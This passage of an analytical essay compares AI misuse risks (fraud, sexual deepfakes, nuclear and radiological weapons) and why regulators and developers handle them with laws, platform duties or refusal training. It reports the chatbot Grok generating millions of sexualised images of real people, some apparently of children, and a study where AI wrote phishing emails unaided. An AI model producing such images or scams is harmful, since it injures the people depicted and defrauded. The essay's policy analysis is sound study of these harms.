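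The share that AI adds could be higher or lower than 4%. Many victims can't tell that a machine wrote a message or imitated a voice, so the complaints miss some cases. But some of these criminals would have succeeded without AI, and some victims may have mentioned AI only because the scam promised profits from an AI investment.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how AI could aid fraud by sending phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked on the link when AI had researched the recipient and written the message by itself, the same share as for messages from human experts. For a generic message, the share was 12%. AI gave experts no advantage per message, but it could bring a beginner up to their level and let either send far more messages. As in cybersecurity, measuring uplift per attempt would miss much of the harm.

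Worldwide losses are much harder to estimate. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, whose members include banks and technology companies, put them at $1.03 trillion in 2024 and $442 billion in 2025. Fraud almost certainly didn't fall by half in a year, so the gap mostly reflects the uncertainty of such surveys. If AI's 4% share of American losses also applied to the lower worldwide figure, AI would be involved in about $18 billion of losses a year.

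That is close to one estimate for biological weapons. The experts who reviewed Righetti's model expected a future AI system to add about 2,000 deaths a year, or $17.5 billion at his value of $8.75 million per life. Righetti's own estimate was about $100 billion. The comparison is crude, because fraud moves money from victims to criminals while a death is a complete loss, and the biological estimate is for an AI system more capable than those in the trials. But it suggests that fraud isn't obviously the smaller harm.

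Fraud still falls far short of the developers' standards for severity. To cause $200 billion in damage, AI would have to account for nearly half of the $442 billion. In one case in 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. California's law on catastrophic risk sets its minimum for one incident at $1 billion, forty times as much.

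Banks, telephone companies and advertising platforms can stop a scam without knowing whether AI wrote it. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, which gives them a strong reason to block suspicious payments. Ofcom's draft *Fraudulent Advertising Code of Practice for Category 1 services* (2026) recommends measures that the largest social media services should take against fraudulent advertisements. Having AI models refuse to write scam messages would achieve less, because these messages often look like ordinary business emails.

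Fraud is also so common that if a new bank rule prevents a tenth of it, the drop can show up in the statistics within a year or two. Deliberate epidemics are too rare for anyone to test a safeguard against them this way.

These remedies best explain why governments and companies fight fraud with criminal law and platform duties instead of capability thresholds. Low salience may also contribute, since few AI researchers mentioned fraud when asked what worried them most. Difficulty of measurement can't be the reason, because fraud is easier to study than almost anything on the lists. The remedies aren't necessarily sufficient, though. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a quarter in 2025, even though fraud was already illegal and banks were screening payments.

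### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images or videos of real people. UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims of them in the previous year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found 13 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. This 265-fold increase is too large to be mainly the result of the charity searching harder, though that may explain part of it.

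The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

AI adds nearly all of the harm from sexual deepfakes. Forgers could paste a face onto another body long before AI, but each picture took skill and time. Now an unskilled person can make a convincing one in seconds. Researchers don't need a trial to establish uplift this large, and Kapoor and colleagues had already found considerable marginal risk in 2024. If developers ranked capabilities by measured marginal risk, they would have good reason to include sexual deepfakes.

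OpenAI's definition of severe harm might even include harm from sexual deepfakes. It covers the "grave injury of thousands of people" without specifying whether the injury must be physical. If lasting psychological harm counts, an episode on the scale of Grok's could qualify. It would also meet the criterion that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because nobody can recall an image once strangers have copied it.

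A capability threshold would do little good, however, because image models passed any reasonable threshold years ago. Laws against sexual deepfakes and the products that make them are more useful. Legislators can describe the forbidden images fairly exactly, which they can't do for a persuasive message or a question about virology, and hardly any legitimate work depends on such images. Consent is the difficult part because a filter can't detect it from a photograph.

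In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union has gone further with amendments to its AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 and ban AI systems for generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026.

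These bans give companies that sell "undressing" apps or run general chatbots a strong reason to change their products. They have much less effect on a person who runs an open-weight image model on a private computer. Authorities can prosecute that person, but usually only after someone discovers the images.

The available remedies best explain why legislators chose bans over thresholds. Salience probably explains the timing of the European ban, since the technology had been available for years and legislators acted within months of the Grok scandal. That vivid episode drew attention to a harm with many actual victims, so salience can influence a rule without the rule being misplaced.

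### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories largely because it can't fully study them outside a classified setting, not because it expected an attack to do little harm. It wrote that basic information about weapon design is public, but building a working weapon takes far more expertise, much of it classified. A builder also needs specialised equipment and fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

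A chatbot cannot supply fissile material, which is scarce because producing it requires large industrial plants and governments guard what they have. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around quantities of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, each roughly enough to make a bomb.

This puts a ceiling on what advice can add:

chance of a weapon = chance of getting the material × chance of building a weapon with it

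Suppose, using invented figures, that a terrorist group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting fissile material and, if it does, a 10% chance of building a nuclear weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in a million. Perfect advice on construction would raise the 10% to 100% and the overall chance to 10 in a million. That is a tenfold uplift, but it adds only 9 in a million to the risk, and better construction advice cannot raise the overall chance above the chance of getting the material. Biological weapons have no equally firm limit, because organisms reproduce and much of the equipment is in ordinary use.

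The argument is weaker if AI can also raise the first term, for example by helping a group hack a storage site or plan a theft. OpenAI's description of the risk includes faster "access to" a nuclear threat as well as its development. Scarcity also protects much less against a government that already has uranium and a nuclear industry. AI might help that government build a weapon sooner or hide the programme from inspectors. Tests that measure only what a novice could do would miss this danger.

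Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, need a separate argument because hospitals and factories use suitable material, making it far less scarce. In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. About 250 people were contaminated and four died, although nobody involved had any expertise. The case suggests that advice may add little to the danger, and that the death toll would usually be far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe and prioritizes research on them.

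Other lists still include these weapons. Google DeepMind keeps them under CBRN, and in April 2026 it added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, which a radiological attack might reach. OpenAI's legal document of May 2026 returns nuclear weapons to one of the company's lists by covering the whole CBRN category, but it sets no separate threshold for them. Its two upper tiers, where a model gives substantial help, describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI again cites the same physical barriers in the document and promises further research.

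Companies can limit the help their models give with nuclear weapons without setting a threshold or measuring uplift. OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building these weapons and tests whether they do. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, developed a classifier that separated worrying from harmless conversations about nuclear technology with 96% accuracy in early tests. Few users lose much from such safeguards, because ordinary research rarely involves weapon design.

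The best explanation for why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons is that it can't run the tests needed to measure how much a model would help someone build them. The scarcity of nuclear material makes the decision easier to defend. If dread had driven the decision, OpenAI would have kept tracking them. Government laboratories with the necessary clearances could run the tests, and they would learn most by testing how much a model would help a state that already has the material.
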